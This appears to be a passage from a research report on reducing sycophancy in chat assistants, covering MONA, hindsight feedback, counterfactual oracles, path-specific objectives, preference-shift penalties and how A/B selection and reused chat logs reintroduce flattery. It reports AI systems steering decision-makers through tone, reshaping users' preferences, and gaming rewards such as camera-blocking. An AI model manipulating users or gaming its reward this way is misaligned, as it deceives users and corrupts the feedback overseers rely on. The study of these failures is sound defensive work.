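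The DeepMind researchers observed this kind of steering in the loan task. They kept MONA's one-step training but replaced the forecast with a simulated outcome. A separate, frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result became the approval. The summarizing model soon learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. Short-sighted training did not prevent the problem once the reward depended on what another decision-maker did next. A user who acts on an assistant's advice is in the same position as the frozen model.

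*MONA* uses the loan result as evidence against RLHS, and argues that developers should keep outcomes out of the reward and deal with sycophancy in single answers by other means, such as giving raters more help. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that hindsight always fails. The loan task rewarded a biased decision, so steering the decision-maker did harm. In the shopping task the outcome was whether customers got what they needed, so steering them towards it was good advice. The disagreement is therefore about how well the measured outcome matches the user's interests. The match is close when the outcome is getting a required product feature, and much less close when it is feeling confident.

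A rater with hindsight also sees only the consequences of what the user chose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended one at $950 as the only suitable model and did not mention another at $770. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned only that it had the right racks. The utility was 0.81 instead of 1 by the researchers' measure, but the revealed outcome would not have lowered the rating.

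Participants in the human study who bought nothing also received no further information. An assistant could exploit this by discouraging people, since nobody finds out how a rejected option would have turned out. An assistant reviewing business plans could become needlessly pessimistic instead of flattering. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with "oracle hindsight", in which the rater receives all the outcome information. Satisfaction and utility then agreed more closely, but this information is easy to provide only when the options and their features are in a table.

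An assistant could also get a better rating by changing the user's standards. The shopping experiments could not test this because every customer's requirement was fixed in advance. A developer could similarly fix the standard by asking users what they want before the conversation and judging the outcome against their answers. This would stop an assistant from lowering the standard afterwards, but it would also ignore users who had learned something and changed their minds for good reason.

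### Using past outcomes to improve early judgement

A developer could combine the methods by using outcomes to train the raters rather than the assistant. Raters, or a model in their place, would study what happened to people who followed earlier advice, then judge new answers before the user reacts. An answer would get credit for resembling advice that had worked, but not for its own outcome.

Heath built a small version of this for the camera game. Two simple classifiers learned from recorded play to predict whether an action would lead to the intended result or to camera-blocking, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera in the test, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent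 that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned forecasts are safe.

Chat raters trained on past outcomes would also need updating, because a new assistant gives advice that the old records don't cover. If the new records come from the assistant's own users, each update lets its influence on them affect the reward again. Updating less often slows this but leaves the raters less able to judge unfamiliar advice.

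## Can feedback be taken from a world in which the user never saw the answer?

Yes, but this works much better for predictions than for advice. A developer can withhold a few answers from users and train only on ratings of those, so that flattering the user earns no reward. Anyone can check a withheld prediction against events, but nobody can follow withheld advice, so events can't show whether it was good. Another method rewards an answer for everything except its effect on the user's preferences. In simulations this slowed the change in preferences but did not stop it. Both methods face the objection that good advice often changes a person's mind, and someone who never received it may not see its value.

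### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions, but it may still gain by influencing the people who read its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will soon be worthless. The prediction bankrupts the company, and the system gets full reward for accuracy. Flattery earns a good rating in much the same way, by helping to cause the reaction that the rating records.

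Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Suppose someone asks it to predict a quantity F, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability ε, nobody sees the answer o. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, scores the answer and pays the reward. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

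R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the best average score to an honest estimate of F. The expected reward for an answer is therefore

ε · (average score when nobody reads it) + (1 − ε) · 0.

An answer can affect events only if someone reads it, and the reward is then zero whatever happens, so a manipulative answer can't increase the reward. The best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

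Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from predictions nobody read. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not, because reading them changed the profits. Training on the predictions people read could have removed that error too, but the network would have learned to predict 10.5 for that company, a figure that comes true only because people read it (0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 10.5 = 10.5).

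### Withholding answers from a chat assistant's users

The equivalent for a chat assistant is to withhold a small share of its answers and train only on ratings of those. Somebody other than the user must rate them, since a user who rates an answer has read it. In the example of the flawed business plan, the owner has received no flattery, so the 3 points of carry-over disappear and candour wins 3 to 2. Decoupled approval gives the same result if flattery only improves the owner's mood. Withholding the answer also works if flattery would have convinced the owner that the plan was brilliant, because the owner never reads the answer.

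Counterfactual feedback doesn't remove the raters' standing bias or stop an answer from persuading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer. That assumption is reasonable for a program that looks up a share price, but not for a person who reads an eloquent defence of a bad plan.

The method also wastes most conversations. If a developer withholds 1% of answers, collecting 10,000 ratings takes a million questions. That leaves 10,000 users without a reply, and the assistant learns nothing from the other 990,000 answers. The developer could instead generate new answers to old questions, so that every user still gets a reply. Paid annotators who judge answers to other people's questions already do something close to this.

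A user who gets no reply may also ask again or try another assistant. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids withholding real answers by moving the hidden cases into the system's internal model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. But if real people never see a blank screen, the system has no direct record of how they would respond to one. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

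### Why predictions are easier to score than advice

Suppose the owner of the business plan asks how likely the business is to fail within two years, and the true chance is 80% if nobody warns them. The forecast is scored by its negative squared error, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. If the assistant's answer stays hidden from the owner, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.16 on average, and a flattering forecast of 0.2 scores −0.52. Training on these scores favours candour without anyone having to judge the answer's tone, although each score takes two years to arrive.

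The counterfactual oracle also doesn't penalize the assistant for warnings that work, because it never scores the forecasts people read. If the owner reads the forecast and fixes the plan, the business may survive, and a system that scored the forecast against this outcome would penalize the assistant. Holtman similarly points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help prevent them.

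Now suppose the owner asks how to fix the plan. If nobody reads the answer, nobody acts on it, so what happens to the business is no evidence of whether the advice was good. Armstrong and O'Rourke note the same limit for medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. A developer could carry out the hidden advice on somebody's behalf, but this is impossible for most of what people ask a chat assistant. Simulating the outcome is easier, but then the advice influences a simulated decision.

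Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a comparison for questions of this kind, as part of a different design in which people do read the answer. The oracle picks one research project from a list, people fund both that project and a randomly chosen one, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice does. A developer could test an assistant this way by having it choose among five revisions of a business plan and giving some owners its choice and others a random one. An assistant that can only pick from a list has little opportunity to flatter. But the developer would have to compare something like sales, because comparing the owners' satisfaction would make the reward depend on their reactions again.

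### Ignoring one route to the reward

*MONA* analyzes incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows from causes to effects trace the routes from a system's decision to its reward. For a chat assistant, one route runs from the answer through its usefulness to the rating, and another runs through the user's preferences. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that such a chain shows only that the incentive is possible, whereas its absence rules the incentive out.

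The counterfactual oracle breaks every causal chain that runs through a reader. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose breaking only the chains that run through parts of the world designers want the system to leave alone. They call a part of the world delicate if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. A user's preferences are delicate in this sense, since few designers would want to specify which preferences people ought to have.

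If Z(a) stands for the user's preferences after answer a, ordinary training rewards

R(a, Z(a)),

the rating of answer a by a user whom that answer has influenced. A path-specific objective rewards

R(a, Z(d)),

where d is a default answer. The assistant still gets credit for how useful a is, but the judgement comes from the preferences the user would have had after d. Changing the user's preferences then earns nothing.

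Counterfactual feedback can correct for drift, which decoupled approval can't. After three rounds of flattery in the business-plan example, the standing bias b is 2.5, and flattery scores higher even without carry-over. If the developer knows that b would have stayed at 1 without the flattery, the path-specific scores are 2 for flattery and 3 for candour.

The result depends on how the developer estimates the missing preferences. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways:

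- Simulate how preferences would develop under a default policy that the designers trust.
- Assume a rule for how preferences usually develop.
- Hold preferences fixed, for example at their initial values.

Each imagined world can start from the user's original preferences or from their present ones. If the developer starts from the present preferences in every round, b is 2.5 in the imagined world too, and flattery still scores higher. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case in which the default is another answer from the assistant's current policy. With that default, the imagined user has been living with the same flattering assistant, so decoupled approval can't undo drift in the user's preferences.

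Experiments can identify these path-specific effects only over a single step. After that, the same event can lie on both paths. For example, a user's next message may affect both their later preferences and how useful later answers are, and no experiment can allow one effect while blocking the other. Developers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate them.

### An ice cream and a recommender

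Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective on a toy problem in which an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long way, because its objective assumes that the person will not move.

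When 10% of its actions were random, the path-specific agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. The objective removes the agent's incentive to cause a change, but not its incentive to exploit one that has already happened. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by making a user fond of flattery, but it could still gain by flattering a user who already liked it.

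The second test used an earlier simulation by Krueger and colleagues of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. This favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but left the recommender free to earn their loyalty.

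Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating preferences slowed the change in users' interests. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, as they did to some extent even with a random recommender. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that accidental influence rarely does harm. Nobody has shown that people's taste for flattery is stable in this way. An assistant that praises users for some other reason, such as agreeable examples in its fine-tuning data, may change their standards without any incentive to do so.

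Choosing what counts as delicate is also a moral decision. Users' loyalty to a news recommender seems harmless when it comes from good service. But some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o, and a developer might reasonably treat attachment as delicate too.

A simpler version of the method rewards the system according to a frozen model of the user's preferences. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether this is always safe. On one plausible interpretation, a recommender trained this way would still adapt to how its content influences people, so the influence would be goal-directed even though the usual diagram shows no incentive for it. The paper argues that one can trust these diagrams only if the rules governing everything outside the system's decisions don't depend on other parts of the causal model. A reward model that developers keep retraining on users' ratings fails this condition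 because its scores depend on how users have responded.

### Penalizing unnatural shifts

A developer can also try to predict how a new system would change people and penalize unwanted changes before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learned how preferences change. They used the model to predict users' preferences under a new recommender, then compared those preferences with a baseline of natural shifts, the changes that would occur if a recommender showed people random content.

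Their penalized objective adds up three scores for the same content, each based on a different set of preferences: those the user has developed under the recommender, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed naturally. Content that appeals only to people the recommender has changed gets a high first score and low second and third scores.

The test used simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. The recommenders optimized either only the next choice (short-sighted) or engagement over the whole interaction (long-range).

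| Recommender | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-range, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-range, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-range recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, but its content had negative value by the standards its users started with. The penalty made that value positive and cut engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommenders' higher sum isn't independent evidence of success, because they were trained on that sum. The short-sighted recommender without a penalty also shifted preferences, though less, which agrees with the evidence that myopic optimization limits influence without eliminating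 it.

Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers trained long-range recommenders on the learned model instead, the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model ranked the two correctly but overestimated the sum without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A developer who relied on such a model might choose the better system but underestimate the harm the other would do.

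A natural baseline is harder to find for a chat assistant than for a recommender. Random articles roughly show what someone might read without a recommender, but random replies wouldn't show what someone would think without an assistant. The alternatives are no assistant or a deliberately plain one, though a plain assistant also influences people.

### Whose preferences should count?

Even a perfect estimate of natural preferences wouldn't settle whether those preferences are the right standard for what is good for the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question and find a serious fault in each.

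| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves them pleased |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that natural course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
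| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that preferences follow their natural course | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A standard that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the system could produce | May permit only inaction |

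They place ordinary RLHF closest to final reward, because people judge answers after reading them. On this view, sycophancy is one way to persuade a rater to favour the answer being rated, as are sounding authoritative and hiding information.

The natural shifts reward is closest to path-specific objectives and to the 2022 penalty. It is meant to give the system no reason to change anyone, so its failure is surprising. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. If no one encourages him, he never tries and keeps the ambition. An assistant that serves this natural preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he comes to hate it. The objective rewards this plan even though it changes his preferences as a side effect, because it only withholds credit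 for the change itself.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, is named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It permits a policy only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as having no system. It then rules out a permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for some version of the person and no worse for the rest. In the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, the two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

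These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that assistants can make acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences. Still, developers would need more than better data to decide which compromise to choose.

### Advice that should change the user's mind

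The objection matters for sycophancy because a candid answer often works by changing someone's mind. So far, the raters in the business plan example have recognized the flaw and approved of candour. Suppose instead that the owner rates the answers and can't see the flaw without help. The table gives invented ratings from three versions of the owner.

| Who is judging | Candid answer | Flattering answer | No answer |
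|---|---|---|---|
| The owner before any answer | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The owner after the candid answer | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The owner after the flattering answer | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If the owner's original judgement counts, flattery scores 4 and candour scores 2. A path-specific objective whose default is giving no answer produces the same result, because the imagined owner never learned about the flaw. If each answer is judged by the owner it has influenced, candour and flattery both score 5. ParetoUD permits neither, because the original owner prefers silence to candour and the owner who has understood the flaw prefers silence to flattery.

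One possible solution is to separate what people want from what they believe. The owner wants the business to survive, and both answers could leave that goal unchanged. A developer could treat goals and moods as delicate, let answers change factual beliefs, and ask a well-informed rater which answer best serves the owner's goal. The rater would then prefer the candid answer, but would have to check the facts, because this method also lets false claims about the market change the owner's beliefs.

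However, goals and beliefs are not always separable. An owner who learns from an assistant that the business will take 80 hours a week may decide they don't want it after all. The assistant has changed what the owner wants, and most people would call that good advice. An assistant that kept repeating the same true figure until the owner gave up might be manipulating them. The two cases differ partly in how the assistant changed the owner's mind, which comparing the owner's preferences before and after doesn't capture.

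The missing experiment on drift, in which flattered and unflattered users rate the same answers, would also let a developer estimate how much flattery shifts users' standards on average. If a control group with a plain assistant favoured flattering answers by 1 point and the flattered users favoured them by 2.5, the developer could subtract 1.5 points from the flattered users' ratings of such answers.

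Comparison with a control group gives an average effect, which may hide large changes in a few vulnerable people. Nobody can observe what one person would have thought without the assistant. Participants can also use other companies' assistants, which would affect the control group's standards. If a user rates candour lower, researchers can't tell from the rating whether the user has acquired a taste for flattery or learned to recognize needless harshness.

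### Counterfactuals in language models

Two papers from 2026 apply counterfactuals to sycophancy in language models, but to stop the user from swaying the model, not the reverse. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer when the same prompt contains the evidence but not the pressure. They built test questions with known correct probabilities, in which a user's disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable and as pressure otherwise.

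Under pressure alone, the open model Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77% of the time. To prevent this, Yang and Yeung first ran the model on the prompt without the pressure and recorded the internal activations that carried its answer. They then ran it on the full prompt, replacing the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. In 300 tests, the model resisted pressure and responded to real evidence almost perfectly. A faster version that skipped the first run resisted pressure 73% of the time and responded to evidence 97% of the time.

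Training the model only to resist pressure also cut its response to real evidence to about 1%. A remedy for the model's influence on users could fail in the same way, by preventing useful persuasion along with manipulation. Researchers should therefore measure both, and a test could include true warnings that should change a user's mind and compliments that should not.

Yang and Yeung's method also needs someone to write a version of the prompt without the pressure, which is hard if one sentence contains both pressure and evidence. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) has a similar goal for open-ended answers. It proposes training methods that make a model ignore irrelevant details about the user and that work with existing reward models for helpfulness. Both papers' methods edit the prompt, so they are closer to consistency training than to counterfactual feedback.

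Simulated users would allow a more direct test because researchers can copy them. In the action-advice setting of Williams and colleagues, researchers could copy each user just before the risky advice, give the copy a neutral answer, and have the copy rate the assistant's next message. Training on the copies' ratings should remove the reward for getting users to enjoy the risk. Testing whether it also discourages good advice would require including users who start with a false belief and have good reason to give it up.

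## What changes if users' ratings are kept out of the reward altogether?

If users' ratings don't enter the reward, training doesn't reward an assistant for putting its users in a good mood. But a company can still let users' approval decide which version it releases, and train on conversations that users chose to keep. Both practices can favour flattery even if nobody rates an answer. Leaving out ratings also loses information about failures that users notice but paid raters and model judges miss.

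Under this remedy, developers train on the judgements of paid raters, on written principles and on model judges, and use deployment feedback only to find faults. In the business-plan example, raters who have never received the assistant's flattery add no carry-over, so if their own bias b is 1, candour scores 3 and flattery 2. If b is 2.5, flattery scores 3.5 and candour 3, and excluding users' ratings from the reward doesn't help.

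Paid raters could develop such a bias outside work, since many presumably use chat assistants too. Daily AI use rose sharply among the participants in *PRISM-X*, so raters without this exposure are becoming harder to find.

### How approval gets back in

| Route | How users' approval enters | A way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | The company releases the version that users like best | Let test users reject a version but not pick the winner |
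| Retention targets | Managers prefer versions that bring users back | Leave usage out of launch decisions |
| Predicted reactions | A model trained on users' reactions scores new versions before launch | Use the score only to notice unexpected changes |
| Prompts taken from complaints | Training concentrates on whatever users complained about | Ask outside raters which answer is better, not which one settles the complaint |
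| Reused chat logs | Users keep, share or continue the conversations they like | Choose logs without regard to users' reactions |

Commercial pressure to please users comes from more than retention targets. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and interface metrics also reward quick, pleasant exchanges, while companies rarely measure what happens to users later.

Predicted user reactions can affect which model a company launches even if they are kept out of the reward, because the company could reject a candid version that scored low on them. Han and colleagues report that models like their Love-reaction model predicted several other user signals well, although retention was harder to predict.

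Complaints are a less obvious way for users' liking for flattery to affect the reward. People who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it. Suppose 1,000 owners of flawed business plans receive candour and another 1,000 receive flattery. If 10% of the first group complain of harshness and 1% of the second object to the flattery, the developers get 100 complaints about candour and 10 about flattery. Collecting more training prompts from these complaints doesn't in itself reward flattery, but asking raters whether the new answer would have satisfied the person who complained does.

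### Choosing the best-liked version

Choosing between finished versions is a form of optimization, even if nobody trains on the users' verdict. Suppose a company has n candidate versions, which flatter the owners of flawed plans 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Let ρ be the correlation between a version's flattery and its approval score in an A/B test. If flattery and approval follow a joint normal distribution, the expected flattery of the best-liked version is

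30 + 10 · ρ · m(n) percent,

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's approval lies m(n) standard deviations above average, and its flattery lies ρ times as many standard deviations above average.

| Number of candidates n | m(n) | Flattery of the winner, ρ = 0.5 | Flattery of the winner, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
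| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 36% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 38% | 42% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40% | 46% |

These inputs are invented, but the winner's expected flattery rises with n whenever ρ is positive. The effect also accumulates if every release starts from the previous winner and the new candidates vary around it as before. When ρ is 0.5, five successive releases, each chosen from ten candidates, raise flattery from 30% to about 68% in total.

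Still, selection is much weaker than training on ratings. Choosing among ten versions gives the company at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about what users like, whereas a reward built from a million ratings can affect the model's behavior in many situations. Selection also can't produce a kind of flattery that no candidate had. Keeping ratings out of the reward therefore removes most of the pressure toward flattery, provided the candidates don't differ much in flattery for other reasons.

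A company can limit the effect by using the A/B test only to reject versions. If ρ is 0.5 and the company discards the half that users liked less, then chooses from the rest on unrelated grounds, expected flattery is 34% regardless of how many versions it tested. If it discards only the least-liked tenth, expected flattery is 31%.

Companies do sometimes test many versions of a model on the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that some companies could test versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

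Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of several measured scores is, on average, higher than a single score, as long as the scores vary at all. When they entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Luck raises the winning model's score without making the model more flattering, so a noisy test has a lower ρ and selects less strongly for flattery.

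Singh and colleagues measured scores, not sycophancy. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tend to prefer the more agreeable of two answers. A company that picks its release by Arena score is therefore probably selecting for agreeableness to some degree, along with whatever else voters like.

### How selection can undo myopic training

Selection can also restore an incentive that developers removed from training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

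In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by one point. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, which is the intended behavior in this test. Cooperating corresponds to an assistant that gives up some reward now to make its user easier to please later.

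Without selection, the myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The ranking used each learner's reward at the last step before the comparison. A learner that had been cooperating earned 0 at that step, while one that had been defecting earned −0.5, so selection tended to copy the cooperators. With large populations and frequent comparisons, cooperation often became common, although the reward and the myopic training rule had not changed.

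This happened even when selection took place after every step, which left no period longer than one step to optimize over. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the higher-reward situation. A similar correlation misled the Q-learning agents of Uesato and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation in myopic Q-learning without selection. The agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible.

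They then took the simulated news recommenders that Farquhar and colleagues later reused and selected those that best predicted clicks. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might pass a test for this problem that a stronger one would fail.

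A company that releases a few versions a year selects far less intensively than this, but a long A/B test has the same structure if each user stays with one version. A version that has made its users more generous raters by the final week will get higher ratings that week, even if its training ignored later ratings.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices reward in one step moves to a different copy for the next, so another learner collects the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

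Swapping did not work for the news recommenders. It hardly affected how quickly or how far users' interests changed under selection, and it mainly slowed learning without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method did not suit this simulation because the copies of the environment drifted apart, so a good recommendation in one could be bad in another.

For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be to reassign test users to versions at random every day. Suppose flattering a user one day adds 1 point to their rating the next day. If users keep the same version, the flattering version gets that point. If the company reshuffles them daily between a candid and a flattering version, both get half a point on average, and the flattering version loses this advantage.

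Flattery would keep two other advantages. Users would still rate an answer just after reading it, so flattery would keep its 3 points of immediate carry-over and win 5 to 3. And if flattery makes people like flattery itself more, shuffling spreads that taste among all the test users, which helps the flattering version wherever the taste came from. Using raters who have tried neither version would avoid both problems.

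### Training on the conversations users keep

Chat logs can carry users' approval into training without any ratings. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that people tend to post or reuse the outputs they are happy with, and that later models learn from those outputs. For example, GPT-3.5's training data included web text from after GPT-3's release, some of which users had produced with GPT-3.

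They prove that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The main step is short. REINFORCE changes the model in the direction

average of R(y) · ∇log π(y | x),

where R(y) is the reward for output y. If R is 1 for outputs that people kept and 0 for the rest, the discarded outputs contribute nothing. What remains is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the kept outputs, up to a constant factor, and this is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on those outputs changes the model. Users' choices therefore act as a reward that nobody wrote down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could conflict with safety training.

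In their experiments, a small model tried to solve 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains. A program discarded the wrong solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the next version on the correct ones. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles in two domains and five times as many in the third, though these were the same puzzles it had trained on. The results show how strongly repeated selection can change a model, but not that selection by users makes it sycophantic, because flattery couldn't affect which solutions the program kept.

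For the business plan, suppose users keep flattering answers twice as often as candid ones, and each new version reproduces the mix of answers that users kept from the last one. The odds of flattery then double with every version, so its share rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Mixing in logs from earlier versions, as Corrêa and colleagues did with solved puzzles, would slow this down.

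Developers can also train models on users' replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats each reply as hindsight on the previous answer and uses the model's own interpretation of the reply to decide which parts of that answer to make more or less likely. This improved how well models followed instructions, and irrelevant replies did little harm. However, the method can't by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones. It might also have trouble when users reject fair criticism of their plans, because those replies are relevant and sincere but would teach the model to be less candid.

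### What developers lose without users' feedback

Han and colleagues at Meta make the strongest case for training on users' reactions. They argue that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, so training on annotators' judgements optimizes for what researchers think people want. Real users differ in their goals, circumstances and values, and they far outnumber the annotators any company could hire.

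Users also know when an answer has failed. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models fixed more faults when they had the user's complaint. The table gives the share of revisions that fixed the fault.

| Source of the fault | Model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |
| Deliberate errors | Large | 86% | 96% |
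| Deliberate errors | Small | 43% | 78% |

The figures for real conversations depend on an unreliable checker, but complaints helped in every case.

A model judge is a poor substitute for this information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the large model compare pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It picked the right one 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it needed the complaint. A developer who replaces users with a model judge therefore loses the most information about faults that the model struggles to find on its own.

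It is less clear whether training on such feedback makes models better overall. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' replies helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame disappointing results of this kind on model judges. In their test with deliberate errors, the judge rated the large model's revisions made without the complaint higher than those made with it in 38% of cases and lower in 27%, with the rest tied, although fewer of the revisions made without the complaint had fixed the error.

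Passing users' complaints to an outside rater while ignoring their scores would keep the part of the feedback that someone can check. The rater can test a complaint that the code crashes on an empty file, but a heart or a thumbs-up contains no claim to test. Complaints about advice are harder to check, because "you're being too negative" may be either a fair criticism or a reaction to candour.

Some feedback reflects personal needs rather than faults in the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest depended on the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan. Paid raters can't guess such needs, but users can state them in advance. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a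 problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. Outside raters could then judge an answer by the role the user chose, without knowing whether the user liked it.

### What OpenAI and Meta have said and done

Neither company has described plans to keep users' reactions out of training. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that user feedback is "critical to our decisions", and the reforms it promised concerned launches. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch and publish known limitations with each update. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It also admitted that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

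Han and colleagues want to make more use of feedback, and name retention, engagement and trust as possible future targets. To control the needless farewells, they suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. Their paper presents research and recommendations, which Meta may or may not have adopted.

| Company | Stated policy or aim | Documented practice | What remains unverified |
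|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test for sycophancy, and block launches over behavior even if A/B tests look good | Published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and used such scores in its training; trained GPT-5's router on users' preferences | What score a version must reach, and whether a bad score has ever stopped a launch |
| Meta | Researchers recommend checking releases against predicted Love reactions, along with helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety | Trained models on predicted Love reactions and tested them on the public | Whether Meta uses the check, and how much weight it has |

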